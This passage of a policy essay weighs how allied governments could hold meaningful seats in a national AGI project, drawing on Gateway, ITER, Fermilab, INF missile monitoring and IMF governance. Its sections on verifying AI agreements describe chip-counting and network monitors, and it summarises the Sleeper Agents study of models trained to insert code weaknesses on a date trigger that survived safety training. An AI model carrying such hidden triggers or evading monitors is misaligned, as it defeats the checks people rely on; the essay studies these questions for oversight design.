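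The Space Review (2026), however, calls the decision one of the least surprising parts of NASA's plans, since the previous year's budget had already targeted Gateway for cancellation. Congress funded Gateway anyway, but NASA still stopped work on it. A law that funds a project therefore protects partners less than one that gives them rights in it.

| Partner | What it was providing for Gateway | What it was to receive | What had happened by late 2026 |
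|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | A living module, with Japan, and one for communications and refuelling | Three astronaut flights to Gateway | It sought places on the surface instead and was studying how to reuse the hardware |
| Canada | A robotic arm, Canadarm3 | A flight around the Moon and a later one to Gateway | The first flight took place in April 2026; it planned to adapt the arm |
| Japan | Part of the living module | Flights for its astronauts, with separate places on the surface in return for a lunar rover | The rover was still useful for a base on the surface |
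| United Arab Emirates | An airlock | A flight to Gateway | It had promised to support the new plan |

Canada had already received part of what it was due, since Jeremy Hansen flew around the Moon on Artemis II. ESA had already paid for hardware under the first agreement, but its promised flights were all to a station that NASA no longer planned to build, so it was starting a second negotiation. In The Standard's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*, ESA's Aschbacher wonders how many places Europeans could have on the lunar surface and what "countervalue" Europe would have to offer.

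NASA did still need ESA to supply the service module for Orion, the American capsule, including its main propulsion. By March, ESA had delivered four of the six modules and was building the others. In June NASA named the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano as pilot of Artemis III, making him the first ESA astronaut on an Artemis crew (Space Daily, *On June 9, 2026, NASA named Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano as pilot*, 2026). The service modules may have helped Europe get this seat. But NASA plans to buy more commercial, reusable hardware after Artemis V, so the modules may not give Europe leverage for long.

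Before the March announcement, Aschbacher had promised that NASA would see "a very united Europe". By September, Italy had made its own offer, committing $5 billion to a habitat for the American base, according to Parsonson (2026) in *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*. The headline links the money to two astronaut places. The deal may be good for Italy, but a host that can bargain with members separately has less need to satisfy the group. Allies hoping to negotiate as a bloc over AI would have the same problem if one of them could get a better seat alone.

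In August, the Canadian Space Agency said it would adapt Canadarm3's technology for work on the Moon (*Canada intends to repurpose Canadarm3 investments*, 2026). In November, Canada was still considering what to do with its $1.68 billion stake, according to Boucher (*NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3's future*, 2026).

ESA has started to look for alternatives. Jones (2026), in *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*, presents Europe's choice as "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?" Infobae's *La ESA deberá seguir colaborando con la NASA para pisar la Luna* (2026) reports that ESA planned to ask its members on 15 December to redirect €260 million, some of it from work that NASA had stopped unilaterally. Part of the money would fund a study of a European system for carrying astronauts. The system has a preliminary cost of about €9 billion by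 2036 and would reach only low Earth orbit, so Europe would still depend on NASA to land anyone on the Moon.

### Rivals on ITER's council

ITER is the best example of rivals governing a technical project together. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. They jointly fund an organisation that owns and runs the reactor, which would produce energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei. According to Forethought, members decide some matters by weighted vote and others unanimously. The European Union has about 45% of the votes and each of the others around a tenth, in line with their contributions. Members must agree unanimously to elect the director-general, approve the budget, change how costs are divided, admit new members or amend the agreement.

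The two kinds of rule give members very different amounts of power. Suppose ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority of the weighted votes, with 45% for Europe and just over 9% for each of the other six members. Europe would need only one ally to win. Its vote would decide the result in 62 of the 64 possible combinations of the other members' votes, while China's and America's would each do so in only 2 of 64. Under unanimity, each of the seven can block a decision alone. Rivals can perhaps tolerate European control of routine business because no majority can set the budget or appoint the director-general over their objections.

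Members contribute mostly finished parts, which each member's own agency orders from domestic companies and ships to France. Several members often make the same type of component so that more of them learn how to make it. Members also receive free licences to use the project's inventions in publicly funded fusion research. Because they gain skills as well as results, China and the United States have a reason to stay even when they lose a vote.

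The arrangement is also slow. Parts from different countries have to fit together, and a defect in one member's work can delay all the others. The first experiments, once planned for 2016, are now due in 2034. A host racing to build AGI would be unlikely to accept such delays, and would find a training run harder to divide than a reactor.

The United States left ITER, the international fusion project, during the design stage in 1998, after Congress stopped funding it. Europe, Japan and Russia continued and designed a smaller, cheaper reactor. The United States rejoined in 2003, shortly before a dispute over where to build it. China and Russia supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. In 2005 the parties agreed on the French site and compensated Japan with a larger share of jobs and contracts than its contribution would justify, and the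 right to propose the first director-general. A vote could not have produced this agreement, because Japan could have refused to join.

The final ITER agreement, signed in 2006, made leaving harder. Europe, as host, can't withdraw at all. The other members can withdraw only after ten years, and would still owe their share of the construction costs. But Congress cut almost all of the American contribution for 2008 while the United States remained a member, so even a strict exit clause could not guarantee payment.

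Russia remained a member of ITER after 2022. In November 2022, a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across left St Petersburg for the reactor site in France. Many of the governments that voted to end cooperation with Russia at CERN were still working with it at ITER, through the European Union. One reason was practical, as Russia was making specialised parts that would have been slow and expensive to replace. Another was legal, as Russia was a full party to the ITER agreement but only an observer at CERN. Because both reasons applied, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

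### Foreign funders at an American laboratory

The Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment at Fermilab is the closest in structure to a national AI project with foreign seats. It will send a beam of neutrinos, tiny particles that pass easily through rock, from Illinois to detectors in a former gold mine in South Dakota. The US Department of Energy owns Fermilab and pays for most of the facilities. CERN and research agencies from several countries supply equipment.

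These partners sit on two bodies. The International Neutrino Council advises the department and Fermilab's management. On the Resources Review Board, the funding agencies check whether each is delivering the money and equipment it promised. The department, rather than either body, decides whether the project goes ahead, through a series of formal approvals that run from the first statement of need to the start of operations. These approvals resemble the checkpoints in the Hastings-Woodhouse plan for an AI project, except that foreign partners have no vote at any of them.

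The partners control their own contributions. CERN, for example, agreed to provide the steel vessels for the first two detectors, its first large investment in an American facility. Each vessel will hold about 17,000 tonnes of liquid argon. If CERN withheld the vessels, the Americans would need years to replace them, but European physicists would also lose an experiment they wanted.

By 2022 the estimated American cost had roughly doubled to about $3 billion. The department divided the project into stages and planned to begin with two of the four detectors. Foreign agencies could comment, and some could adjust what they supplied, but the department decided what American money would buy and when.

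A resources board would still be worth having on an AI project. To check that everyone had contributed fairly, its members would need to see a schedule, a budget and an equipment list showing the number of chips and the runs they were reserved for. A host might agree to show these figures to an ally that supplied some of the chips, because the ally would have an ordinary business reason to ask.

The Department of Energy also owns Los Alamos, and a government would be more likely to treat AGI like the weapons research there than like the neutrino research at Fermilab. A partner therefore can't count on the department being as open with an AI project as it is at Fermilab.

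### Votes or parts?

| | CERN | Space station | ITER | Fermilab neutrino project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member states, with one vote each | Partners by consensus, or NASA's chair on technical matters | Members, by weighted vote or unanimity | The US Department of Energy |
| What non-voting participants receive | Council meetings and documents | No separate observer role; partners have liaison staff and reviews | Members have full seats | Advisory meetings and reviews of resources |
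| Who owns the equipment | CERN, with many detector parts from outside institutes | Whoever supplied each part | The ITER organisation | Mainly the United States, with equipment from partners |
| Who can use the results | Anyone, once CERN publishes them | Depends on the user; ownership of a module is not enough | Members, through shared licences | Participating scientists, then the public |
| What happened in a dispute | Russia lost its observer status and later its cooperation agreement | Russia stayed after 2022 | The US left and returned; Russia stayed after 2022 | The US delayed half of the detectors |

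Voting rules mattered for budgets, appointments and the choice of new programmes. In disputes over whether a partner could stay, or whether the leading state would keep its promises, a partner seems to have gained more from supplying something the others could not easily replace than from having a vote. The clearest evidence is that Russia was treated differently at CERN and on the space station. The special clause about Canada's withdrawal also suggests that American negotiators considered how hard a partner's contribution would be to replace.

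Gateway shows why supplying parts isn't always enough. Europe's living module was specialised and expensive, but useful to NASA only if NASA wanted a station in lunar orbit. The service module was more valuable because it was part of the capsule NASA still intended to fly. An ally should therefore supply an AI project with something the host will need whatever it decides to build, such as the machines that make advanced chips. Like the living module, a data centre designed for one type of training could lose its value if the host changed its plans.

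The four projects don't show that votes are unimportant, because the sample is small and partners that supplied important parts usually had strong legal rights too. On the space station this was deliberate, since partners earned their place in its management by supplying equipment. Russia's position at ITER might have been weaker if the other members could have removed it as easily as CERN's Council suspended an observer. Japan's compensation in 2005 came from its ability to refuse consent to the reactor's site, rather than from any part it supplied.

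All four projects also had fewer secrets to protect than a frontier AI project would. A country that helps find a new particle loses little when CERN publishes the result, but a host that shared its best AI training method could lose its lead. The station's partners did worry about military research and the theft of technology, but none of them expected the station to give its owner power over the others. Governments could therefore let foreigners see more and forgive more broken promises than they would on a project that might decide a war.

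The slower pace of science also gave partners time. Europe spent nine years turning what remained of the solar-polar mission into Ulysses, and ITER continued without the United States for almost five. AI research can change much faster, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's work in 2026 suggests. If AI could help the host design a substitute for a partner's contribution, an ally that expected to have leverage for years might have it for only months.

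## Have rivals ever accepted each other's observers at strategic sites?

China and the United States can sit together on ITER's council partly because a fusion reactor threatens neither of them. Weapons plants are a harder test. For decades, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspectors because it feared they would spy, according to The American Conservative. Then, in the summer of 1988, it and the United States each let the other post monitors at the gate of a missile plant, and the American monitors stayed for 21 years.

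### Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to *Russian Inspection Station*, a local history from Utah. Each side also wanted to know that the other was not building replacements.

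This was difficult at Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals. Its factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, and both left the plant in closed canisters, so the Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave in an SS-25's canister.

The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 monitors at one of the other's plants for 13 years. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* notes that START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, extended the American mission. That mission ended in 2009.

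The monitors could weigh and measure any vehicle big enough to carry a missile stage, and look inside if the host said the vehicle held no missile. They could also patrol the outside of the perimeter. They couldn't enter the workshops or search smaller vehicles. Eight times a year, the Americans could pick a canister at random and have it opened, according to an official history of the inspections reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

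Random checks deter large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year (an invented figure). If one of them was an SS-20, opening eight canisters would give the Americans a 10% chance of finding it. If five were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be 42%.

The Soviet monitors went to Magna, near Salt Lake City, where a plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* says the first team of 22 men arrived on 2 July 1988. They began work three days later, although the plant had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the treaty took effect. The United States had no plant that raised the same problem as Votkinsk, so it chose to open Magna for the sake of reciprocity.

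Reciprocity also affected daily life at the two plants. In the first weeks at Votkinsk, the American commander and his Soviet hosts discussed whether monitors were getting equal treatment at both sites. If China had observers at an American AI project, Washington would probably want Americans at a Chinese one, and each government would consider its own observers abroad when deciding how to treat its visitors.

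### The X-ray scanner

The Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan to scan each railcar that carried a declared missile and show whether the second stage belonged to an SS-20. The treaty authorised such equipment, and Soviet engineers laid the foundations for the machine's building and put up a shielding wall.

CargoScan still ran late. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* attributes the delay to the system's complexity and the long negotiations over details. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace. The two governments signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures at both plants in December 1989, and technicians installed the X-ray unit the following month.

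In March 1990, Soviet officials sent three missiles out of the plant unscanned, despite American protests, saying that the two sides had not yet settled how the X-ray machine would operate. Its operation mattered because an X-ray that could rule out an SS-20 might also reveal how the Soviets had built the SS-25. The governments then agreed on new procedures, and monitoring continued through its second and third years without another serious dispute.

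Two things helped the treaty survive the quarrel. Its Special Verification Commission had been meeting in Geneva since June 1988 and already spent much of its time on problems at the two gates. The Americans also had other ways to check the missiles, including the right to open canisters. An AI agreement would need a standing forum for disputes and a second method of checking. It would also have to work faster, because several generations of AI models could appear in the 20 months that passed between the treaty taking effect and the installation of the X-ray unit.

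### Measuring one bomb and watching another

In the same summer, the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately from abroad. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

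The American method used an electrical cable in a separate hole about ten metres from the bomb's shaft. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Instruments sent pulses down the cable thousands of times a second and timed the echoes from the crushed end, which showed how fast the shock was moving through the rock. In the same rock, an explosion twice as powerful produces the same pattern stretched by a factor of about 1.26 (the cube root of 2) in both distance and time. The scientists could therefore calculate the yield without seeing the bomb.

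The cable could have picked up other signals from the explosion, so the host needed protection too. A 1990 protocol to the treaty let the host pick which of two identical sets of the visitors' equipment would be used and examine the other for hidden functions. The visitors didn't know which set the host would examine, so they had good reason not to hide anything in either. The protocol helped both countries ratify the treaty that year.

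The observers at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 had much less to do. The United States invited two from each of the other 11 countries on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, including the Soviet Union, to watch it explode two atomic bombs among a fleet of old warships. They watched from a ship many kilometres away. They saw how much damage a bomb could do, but learned little about its design or how many more bombs the Americans had.

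The Bikini tests also did little to reassure Moscow. They began just over two weeks after the United States presented its plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviets could see them as a threat. The Soviets kept working on their own bomb and tested it in 1949. Inviting a rival to watch a demonstration of a powerful AI model might have the same effect, because it would show that the host was ahead without showing what the host planned to do.

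### Looking for a gate

At the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, American monitors needed to know what kind of missile was leaving, and they watched the gate that anything large enough to be one had to pass through. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet monitors needed only the explosive yield of each other's nuclear tests. Both arrangements worked because the monitors could measure what they needed from outside, without learning the secrets of the plant or the bomb.

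Model weights are much harder to check at a gate than missiles. An SS-25 missile weighed about 45 tonnes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second network connection can send a copy elsewhere in 27 minutes, leaving the original in place.

Counting chips is better, because nobody can copy them and few companies can make them. Running a stolen or hidden copy of the two-terabyte model might take only a dozen or so chips, which observers would be very unlikely to find. Training its successor, or running thousands of copies to do AI research, would take far more chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, therefore concentrates on work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

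Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of checks. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on separate devices that monitor the chips' network traffic or their physical signals, such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and each state's own intelligence services. A network monitor could work roughly as follows:

1. The host declares what each group of chips will do.
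2. A sealed device on the network cables records a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if the data change, for whatever enters and leaves the group. The host keeps the data.
3. Inspectors choose some periods at random.
4. The host gives the data and code for those periods to a small computer system that both sides trust.
5. That system repeats the work and tells the inspectors only whether the results match the fingerprints and the declared task was allowed.

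The mathematics is similar to that of opening canisters. If a secret training run used a fraction *f* of the monitored periods and inspectors checked *n* of them, the chance of finding it would be about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the run used 3% of a million-chip project's capacity, inspectors who checked 100 periods would have a 95% chance of finding it. This assumes that repeating the work always exposes a false declaration, and that all the chips are on the monitored network.

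The trusted computer is the weak point, because each side would suspect the other of tampering with it. The 1990 rule about two identical sets of equipment could help, since either side could take apart a machine picked at random. But examining a modern chip is much harder than examining a cable, and the tools for verifying AI agreements are not yet mature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty to halt superintelligence would make the task easier by gathering chips into monitored sites, but neither government has offered to do this.

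A rival may most want to check how a model behaves. Fingerprints can show that the model in use is the one inspectors tested, but not that the tests found everything. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it said 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed it.

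| What the rival wants to know | What could serve as the gate | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips the host has | Chip factories, shipments and data-centre doors | Smuggled chips, and any bought before counting began |
| Whether a large secret training run is under way | Sealed devices on network cables | Data centres the host didn't declare |
| Whether the model in use is the one inspectors tested | A fingerprint check when the chips load the model | Copies running on other chips |
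| Whether the model has a hidden loyalty | None, only tests | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
| What the host uses the model for | None, unless someone reads the host's requests | Nearly everything on a military network |

Resident observers could therefore help answer the first three questions by guarding the seals, counting deliveries and noticing new buildings or power lines. For the last two, a rival would still depend on what the host told it and on its own spies.

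### Would observers calm a rival or provoke it?

A government that can't see its rival's project may assume the worst. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, better satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. This ended the fear of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour and removed one reason to rush into building more missiles.

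But the same photographs showed how few targets an American attack would have to destroy. That September, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, set out how a small surprise strike might disarm the Soviet Union if the crisis over Berlin led to war. Kennedy never ordered one. The Soviets did not know about the plan, but in October an American official announced that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think the announcement helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

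Observers at an AI project could either provoke an attack or prevent one, depending on what the rival already believed. Suppose a rival would attack the project if it thought there was more than a 40% chance that the host was about to gain a decisive lead. If its estimate is 30%, it holds back without an observer. With an observer who always learns the truth, there is a 30% chance that she reports such a lead and her government attacks. If its estimate is 60%, it attacks without an observer, but with one there is a 40% chance that she reports no such lead and prevents an unnecessary war. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that observers are most useful when a rival is already close to attacking, which is also when the host is least likely to let them in.

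The location of a large data centre is hard to hide, because satellites can photograph it and companies often announce it. But an observer on site could learn much more about where to strike, such as where the host keeps its backups and which cooling system has no spare. The INF monitors posed less of this risk because they were counting weapons that both countries had agreed to give up, and neither country expected the next missile to decide the contest between them.

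Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take a different view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominance, and think this threat could deter everyone from seeking it. On this view, some visibility is stabilising, because a state that can see a project clearly is less likely to attack a harmless one. The argument depends on both sides agreeing on what counts as too close. If they don't, an observer's report could start a crisis instead of preventing one.

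A host could reduce the risk by giving the rival an alternative to attacking when an observer reports bad news. If such a report automatically triggered a pause of a few weeks and a meeting between the two governments, the rival would have less reason to act at once, though the host would have to accept that the rival could sometimes slow it down. Narrowing the observer's duties would also help, since an observer who only checked seals and counted chips wouldn't need to know the layout of the cooling system.

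### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far discussed warnings rather than observers. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out chip export controls. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks, and they held a first session on AI's risks and benefits that week (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

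After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

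The channel was still not working in mid-November, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Senior officials mostly contacted each other directly. Even a working channel might have carried little information. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that no federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and argues that Chinese companies don't supply the necessary information either. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington does, but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. It has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

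Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military operations on its own. The agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Observers posted at a gate would find this very hard, since an officer who approves every AI recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

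China's account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Published accounts don't mention any progress on the incident channel. Three days before the summit, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump said both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

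Nobody appears to have proposed mutual observers in these talks. Official statements and press reports from September to November cover alerts, misuse, military decisions and, in one pre-summit report, AI in the control of nuclear weapons. None mentions letting either country place observers at the other's AI sites. Someone may have raised the idea in private, but in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called even an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the near future.

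Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This modest exchange is the most promising item for anyone who eventually wants observers. The countries could go further and repeat the 1988 experiment with AI models. Each would run its own tests on a model the other had chosen, at the other's site, using equipment both had inspected. Each could choose an older model with few remaining secrets. The tests would reveal little about the newest systems, but engineers from both countries would learn whether their instruments worked in the other's data centre before a treaty depended on them.

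## How could a host government empty a seat of content, and what would prevent it?

A host that no longer wants to share decisions can leave its partners' seats in place but remove the information or authority that made them valuable. This will often suit the host better than expelling the partners, because partners that keep their titles and dividends have less reason to retaliate. Most of the methods are also ordinary government tools with legitimate uses, so bad faith is hard to prove.

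### Classification

The simplest method is to classify the papers. Part 117 of title 32 of the US Code of Federal Regulations has detailed rules for keeping secrets from the foreign owners of American defence contractors. The rules apply when a foreigner's power over a company could expose classified information or harm classified work. The company then usually has to adopt one of several arrangements to keep its security clearance.

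| Arrangement | The foreigner's position in the company | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to choose a director | Its shares | Any access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | Can choose a director but doesn't control the company | A director with a voice in the business | Unauthorised access to classified information |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | A minority of directors | The same, and its majority on the board |
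| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Controls the company | Profits, and consent to a few matters such as a merger | Nearly all its power as an owner |

*Mitigation Agreements*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees these companies, describes the usual board under a special security agreement. The board has three outside directors, who are US citizens with security clearances, and one or two cleared American executives. The foreign owner, who may own the whole company, has one or two directors without clearances. A committee of the cleared directors handles all classified matters.

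Under a proxy agreement, three US citizens with security clearances vote the owner's shares. They must have no prior connection to the owner or the company, and they need the owner's approval only for decisions such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of much of the company. Under the regulation, as published in eCFR, the owner retains only "the status of a beneficiary".

BAE Systems, a British company, runs its American business under a special security agreement. The business had sales of about $10 billion a year and employed 38,000 people when Turner (2006), then BAE's chief executive, described it in *Excerpts from the Signature Event featuring Michael Turner*. He and his British colleagues saw the financial results, but he said many areas of technology, products and programmes were "not visible to us".

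Turner wasn't complaining about the agreement, which allowed BAE to work on some of the Pentagon's most sensitive programmes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 14 companies with such agreements in the 1990s and found that the agreements left foreign owners free to pursue legitimate business. A company that mainly wants profits can accept these terms, but an ally that joined an AI project to find out what the project was building could not.

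The rules would apply directly to Bostrom's imagined AGI Corp if it did classified work while foreign governments held enough shares to choose a director. A treaty organisation might fall outside the rules, but the host could copy them into the organisation's founding documents. The host could also copy the supporting plans, which separate the company's e-mail from the owner's and can require escorts, special badges and separate work areas for foreign visitors.

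To protect itself, an ally could ask for a list of documents that its representative and a few named advisers will always receive, whatever their classification. The advisers would need clearances before the project began. The agreement should also bar the board from approving anything based on a safety case its members haven't read.

A determined host could still refuse to hand over the documents. Only an authorised US official can classify information, and the regulations let the government add any restriction it thinks necessary or withdraw access later. But under the agreement, the host could no longer claim that the board had approved the run, and its partners would know immediately that documents were missing.

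### Moving the decision elsewhere

A host can also give the board all its papers and make the important decisions somewhere else. In 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the President, took over the work and paid for part of it with money from secret arms sales to Iran. Some officials involved argued that the ban didn't cover the council because it was not an intelligence agency.

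When congressional committees asked about the reports they had heard, officials gave them false assurances. The operation came to light in late 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. For about two years, the overseers had the legal power to stop the operation but didn't know enough to use it.

Governments also move decisions between international bodies. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the United Nations Security Council for a resolution allowing force, because Russia would have vetoed it. With no such resolution to veto, Russia could not use its veto to block the bombing.

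The host government could move a decision to its defence ministry, which might train a copy of the model for its own purposes. It could also leave the decision to the contractor, which could describe a series of training runs as its own commercial research. The board would still meet and vote on the official model.

If the agreement defined the board's authority by listing agencies or projects, the host could evade it by moving work to one that isn't listed. The agreement should instead define that authority by activity. It could cover every training run above a certain size by anyone under the host's jurisdiction, and every use of the resulting models for AI research. A full account of the host's advanced chips would help the partners notice a large run outside the project.

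This would work much better for training than for uses of a finished model, which need far fewer chips. Partners would probably learn of a secret use only if someone told them or something went wrong, as with the supply plane.

### Informal control

Partners may receive every paper and vote on every decision, and still find that someone settled the outcome before the meeting. The political scientist Randall Stone has studied how this happens at the IMF, where the United States has only about 17% of the votes.

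Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* that international organisations follow formal rules in ordinary times and informal ones when the stakes are high for a leading state. Weaker members get more formal influence than their resources would justify, and in return they let the leading state take temporary control at such times. They accept this because the leading state might leave if it always had to obey the rules, and the organisation would then be worth less to them.

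The theory depends on which states have good alternatives. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, points out that a state that could manage well outside an organisation can't credibly promise to follow a rule that would badly hurt it. Weaker states can make such a promise because they would lose more by breaking it. The United States can easily intervene in the IMF by going directly to its managers, because the executive board is weak and management has wide discretion.

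Stone (2008) tested this in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, using the IMF's own records of which loan conditions borrowers met, which ones the Fund changed or waived, and when it suspended a loan. If his theory is right, the United States should win exceptions to the rules for countries that matter to it and urgently need money. He reports that American influence did limit the conditions on loans, but only for important countries vulnerable enough to ask Washington to intervene. He also used interviews and archives, and examined crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina.

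Other scholars broadly agree that countries important to the United States get easier terms. They disagree about how large the effect is and whether it comes from informal pressure or ordinary voting power. The evidence also concerns favours to borrowers, and overriding an ally on a matter of its own security would be a much more serious step. But Stone expects more informal control where power is very unequal and the leading state's interests change sharply, and an AI project close to AGI would probably meet both conditions.

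On such a project, the host's security adviser might exert informal control by phoning the director and asking him to describe an internal deployment as a test. Nobody would overrule the board, and its minutes would look normal.

Stone's work suggests that partners should leave less to the managers' discretion and more to judges or arbitrators, who have to justify their decisions with legal reasoning. Partners could require the director to give written reasons for important decisions and to record contacts with the host's officials. A partner that objected could take the dispute to arbitrators.

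Stone cites the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as an example of this kind of protection. The United States later weakened it by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear new appeals. Arbitrators on an AI project should therefore stay in office until someone replaces them. Even then, they could only make informal control slower and more embarrassing. That might be enough for ordinary disputes, but not for a decision the host considered vital.

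### Short notice and long papers

One of Stone's five crises also shows how a leading state can hurry a board. On 31 January 1995, President Clinton announced that the IMF would contribute $17.8 billion to a rescue of Mexico, $10 billion more than the Fund had announced a few days earlier. The executive board approved the loan the next day. Several European directors abstained, partly to protest how little say they had been given, but by then refusing the loan could have set off a financial panic.

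The hurry was probably genuine, since Mexico was running out of money. An AI project could face real deadlines too, for instance if a rival was about to release a similar model. A partner would find it hard to tell these from deadlines the host had arranged.

Long papers can have the same effect as short notice. Suppose a partner's delegation of four receives a 3,000-page safety case three days before a vote, and each member can carefully read 60 technical pages a day. By the vote they will have read 720 pages between them, or 24%, and reading it all would take more than 12 days. They could ask an AI model for a summary, but the most capable model available might be the host's own, perhaps even the one under discussion.

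Three rules would help:

- The period of notice begins only when independent reviewers confirm that the papers are complete.
- If the period is too short or the board reaches no decision, the answer is no.
- Partners can pool their experts. Ten more readers would let the delegation finish in four days.

The second rule matters most because it makes delay hurt the side that caused it. A version of Intelsat's 60-day rule, which made some decisions easier to pass after a delay, would instead reward a host for stalling.

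These rules should withstand a host that is merely impatient. A determined host would say that an emergency left no time for them.

### A later law

The host's legislature can override an agreement, on purpose or by accident. The US Constitution makes both treaties and acts of Congress the supreme law of the land, and American courts give them equal rank. If a treaty with direct effect in American law conflicts with a statute, those courts apply the later one.

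The Supreme Court explained the rule in 1888, after importers claimed that a treaty with the Dominican Republic entitled them to bring in its sugar duty-free, as another treaty allowed for Hawaiian sugar. The Court rejected their reading and added that a later tariff law would have overridden the treaty anyway.

In 1986, Congress ordered the government to revoke South African Airways' landing rights as part of its sanctions against apartheid. An agreement between the two countries required a year's notice, but a federal appeals court upheld the immediate cancellation because Congress had clearly ordered it.

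In the other case, the Palestine Liberation Organization had observer status at the United Nations and an office in New York. In 1987 Congress banned the organisation from having offices in the United States, and the Justice Department sued to close the one in New York. A federal judge refused, because the United States had promised in 1947 to let such missions do their work and Congress had not clearly said it meant to break that promise. The observers stayed, but a more explicit statute could have removed them.

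Treaties that don't take direct effect have even less protection. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2008 that they create no enforceable rights in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Partners should therefore want their seats written into a statute as well as a treaty. This would also prevent Congress from legislating in ignorance, as it did with the McMahon Act. But no clause could stop a later Congress from repealing the statute protecting the seats.

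The treaty would still bind the United States under international law, so the partners could demand compensation or suspend their own promises. They could agree in advance on a remedy that wouldn't depend on American judges: their duties to supply the project, and any ban on training their own models, would lapse if the United States legislated against their rights.

Passing a new statute is slow and public, so partners would normally have weeks or months to lobby against it and prepare a response, whereas classifying information can take an afternoon.

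### Expulsion

In 2002 Turkey became a partner in the American-led development of the F-35 fighter aircraft. It committed $175 million, planned to buy 100 aircraft and had a seat on the partners' board overseeing production. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The Pentagon argued that operating the two together could help Russia learn about the F-35's capabilities. bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* reports that Washington rejected Turkey's proposal for a joint technical group on the question.

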